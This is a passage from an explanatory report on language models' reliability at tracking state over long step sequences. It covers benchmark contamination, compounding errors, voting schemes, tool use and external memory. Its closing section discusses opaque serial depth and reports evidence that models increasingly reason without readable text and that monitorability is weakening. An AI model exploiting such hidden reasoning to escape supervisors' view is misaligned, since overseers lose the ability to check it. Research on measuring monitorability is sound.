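| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

GPT-5.2 lost almost 20 points, and it lost more than 20 when the researchers kept the original inputs and only renamed the variables, possibly because it had seen the published questions in training. The researchers used each model's default settings, so the models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Gemini 3 Pro's results show that a model can follow nearly all of these short functions on unfamiliar inputs, so CruxEval has little room to reveal a weakness at state tracking, however sensitive its functions are.

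A model can also get better at CruxEval without getting better at larger programming tasks. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* describes an experiment in which Meta added records of running Python programs, including their intermediate states, to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy at predicting CruxEval outputs rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. But after further training, it scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, compared with 18.6% without the added records.

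## What do the limits mean for relying on language models?

The depth theorems apply to a single forward pass on inputs of unbounded length. A deployed model that reasons in writing makes thousands of forward passes before it answers, and in theory, writing out the steps is enough to follow any finite automaton. So the theorems don't explain why such a model fails when it loses track of the state after a few hundred updates.

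The limits matter more when a model replies without reasoning first. Mozer and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash a story about a man who goes fishing and drives to "the bank". The model gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said the bank was highly likely to have a cash machine. People settle the meaning of such a word without noticing, so Mozer and colleagues consider written reasoning a poor remedy. They add that newer models make this mistake much less often.

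### Telling the causes apart

A model that reasons in writing can still lose the state for several reasons, and each would leave different evidence:

| Cause | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Random slips | Repeated runs go wrong at different steps, and accuracy falls smoothly with length |
| Hard steps | Repeated runs go wrong at the same step, even from a correct state |
| Faulty lookup | The text contains the right state, but the next line uses another |
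| Losing its place | Updates are missing or repeated, and numbering them helps |
| Lack of room | The reasoning stops near the output limit, and a higher limit moves the failure |
| Unfamiliar wording | The same updates in another format give a different accuracy |
| Limited depth | Errors appear when the model skips written steps and vanish when it writes each state |

Gemini 3 Thinking wrote down the number 42 and then failed to use it, and gpt-oss jumped from round 39 of MD5 to round 48. A table of accuracy by length usually can't separate the causes of failures like these. It helps more to read the full reasoning, repeat each run, and restart the model from a correct state partway through. If the model still fails at the same step after a restart, an earlier mistake can't be the reason.

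### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the result. It then gets through $n$ steps with probability

$$p^n \approx e^{-(1-p)\,n}.$$

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
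| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

To complete 10,000 steps correctly 99% of the time, a model can make only about one error per million steps. A test with a few hundred short questions can't measure an error rate that low.

Whether one mistake spoils the result depends on the task. In the cup game, a wrong row stays wrong through later swaps unless a second mistake happens to cancel the first, and the same is true of errors in a counter. But when a program overwrites a variable, any error in the old value disappears. Suppose a program has ten variables, each update sets one of them to a new constant, and the model records 99.9% of these values correctly. Only the last value of each variable counts, so the final state is right about 99% of the time, however long the program runs. In the cup game, the same accuracy per swap would give the right final state about 37% of the time after 1,000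 swaps.

This could help explain why the frontier models that Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal tested did well on overwritten values but not on long runs of counters or swaps. But looking up each variable's latest value would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that slips are the cause.

Steps are often not independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) discusses a pipeline that decides how to tax a sale in five steps, such as classifying the product and finding the rate. An early misclassification can distort every later step. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five steps are right in 77% of cases. At the same accuracy per step, the figure is 95% if the errors all fall on the same difficult cases, and 75% if no two fall on the same case.

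Models also catch some of their own mistakes. *MASIF* (2026) catalogues local errors in runs where several AI agents work together. The agent that made the error repaired it in the same turn or the next in 20.3% of cases, and worked around it in another 14.3%. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, catching a fifth of its errors would only raise its chance of getting through 1,000 steps from 37% to 45%, while catching 99 out of 100 would raise it to 99%. Some errors are much easier to catch than others. A row of cups that reads BCCDE must be wrong because it has two Cs, but a row with two cups swapped looks as valid as the right one.

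### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) corrected errors at every step, before they could affect later steps. They used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes $2^D - 1$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models solved it reliably only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues solved it with 20 disks, in 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

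Each call to the model handled a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Only these passed to the next call, so the text never got long. For every move, the system collected answers until one had $k$ more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right answer wins with probability

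$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If each vote is correct 99% of the time and an answer must lead by $k = 3$ votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves. With $k = 4$, it wins about once in 100 million, which is enough to finish the puzzle 99% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini made roughly one error per 1,000 moves, and $k = 3$ was enough.

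Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, so the system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. With a looser filter, the first two votes would both have been wrong on far more moves than expected by chance. Even with the strict filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how reliably a model carries out instructions. They gave the model both the strategy and the division into steps. They leave open whether every important task can be divided into steps this small and, if so, whether anyone could work out how to divide it.

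### When voting makes things worse

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried one call per move on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of $n$ pieces on a line have to change sides by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. They again put the strategy in the prompt. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the whole puzzle:

| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With voting and lookahead |
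|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 with voting nearly always solved a 288-move puzzle but never a 255-move one, whereas success would fall steadily with length if errors were equally likely at every move. The model almost never erred on most moves, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, even when it started from a correct position. On such moves, voting makes an error even more likely. By the formula above, a model that is right 40% of the time picks the right move in a vote with $k = 3$ only 23% of the time. On the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, the error rate of another model, o4-mini, was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks.

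The hard moves differed from model to model, so they probably reflect quirks of each model rather than inherent difficulty in the puzzle. Combining different models might therefore help. Pushkin and Abbé instead have the model write eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagree, and combine predictions that start from the current position and the one before. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can then detect. However, this method made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves.

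These results suggest that the model needs some of the surrounding steps, but not all of them. In most of the tests, making one call per move worked better than writing the whole solution in one answer or restarting from time to time.

Making one model call per update should work better for pure state tracking than for either puzzle, because the model only has to apply each update, not choose it. It is still inefficient, since the 20-disk solution took more than three million model calls and a short program can print the same moves in seconds.

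### What tools change

Three lines of Python can play the cup game:

```
row = list("ABCDE")
for i, j in swaps:
    row[i-1], row[j-1] = row[j-1], row[i-1]
```

A model that can run code has to write these lines only once, and the result is exact whether there are eight swaps or eight million. The computer does the sequential work, so the Transformer's depth no longer matters. Both puzzle studies ruled out tools, so they measure how well models carry out steps themselves, not how reliable a system with tools would be. Pushkin and Abbé cite a 2025 report in which models that failed to solve such puzzles move by move could write a Python function that produced the complete solution.

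When a model has tools, its reliability depends first on whether it detects that a task needs them. A list of 1,000 swaps obviously calls for a program. A long conversation in which a customer keeps changing an order also requires state tracking, but this is less obvious because the conversation looks like ordinary text.

The model also has to translate the task correctly. Python counts places from 0, which is why the program subtracts 1. If the model forgot this, the program would stop with an error on the eight swaps from the start of the report, and the model could see the error and fix it. With only the first two swaps, the program would return ACDBE instead of BCADE without any warning. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a similar failure in a search agent. The question was about the paternal grandmother of the 7th Earl of Eglinton, but the small model that planned the search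 asked for his mother instead of his father. The model that carried out the searches answered every query correctly, but the final answer was wrong.

When a program tracks the state, it is much safer for the program to read the updates from a file, because a model that retypes thousands of swaps will probably get some wrong. That isn't possible when the updates are sentences such as "Alice and Carl trade", which the model has to interpret one at a time. The program can still carry the state from one sentence to the next, so the model only has to interpret each sentence and doesn't have to update the state as well.

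Records outside the text help in the same way. A coding agent can reread a file instead of remembering every edit it has made, which turns state tracking into a lookup. If the tools in the MD5 experiment had kept the four numbers in a file, the model wouldn't have had to copy them from one call to the next. Some agents carry forward a compressed summary of their earlier work to keep the text within the model's limit. An error in that summary is as hard to undo as a wrong position in a puzzle solved one call at a time, unless the agent can check the summary against the original records.

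### Depth and readable reasoning

Limited depth helps people who supervise AI systems, because a model has to write down any reasoning that needs more sequential steps than one forward pass provides. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations a model can carry out without passing through readable text. They calculate that it is at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, an open Transformer. In a recurrent network it can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so the architectures that track state best could also do more reasoning that supervisors can't read. Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security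 Institute, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without written working even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model also made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. Limited depth therefore makes models write out their reasoning only on problems that are long enough and have no parallel shortcut, and the length required is increasing.
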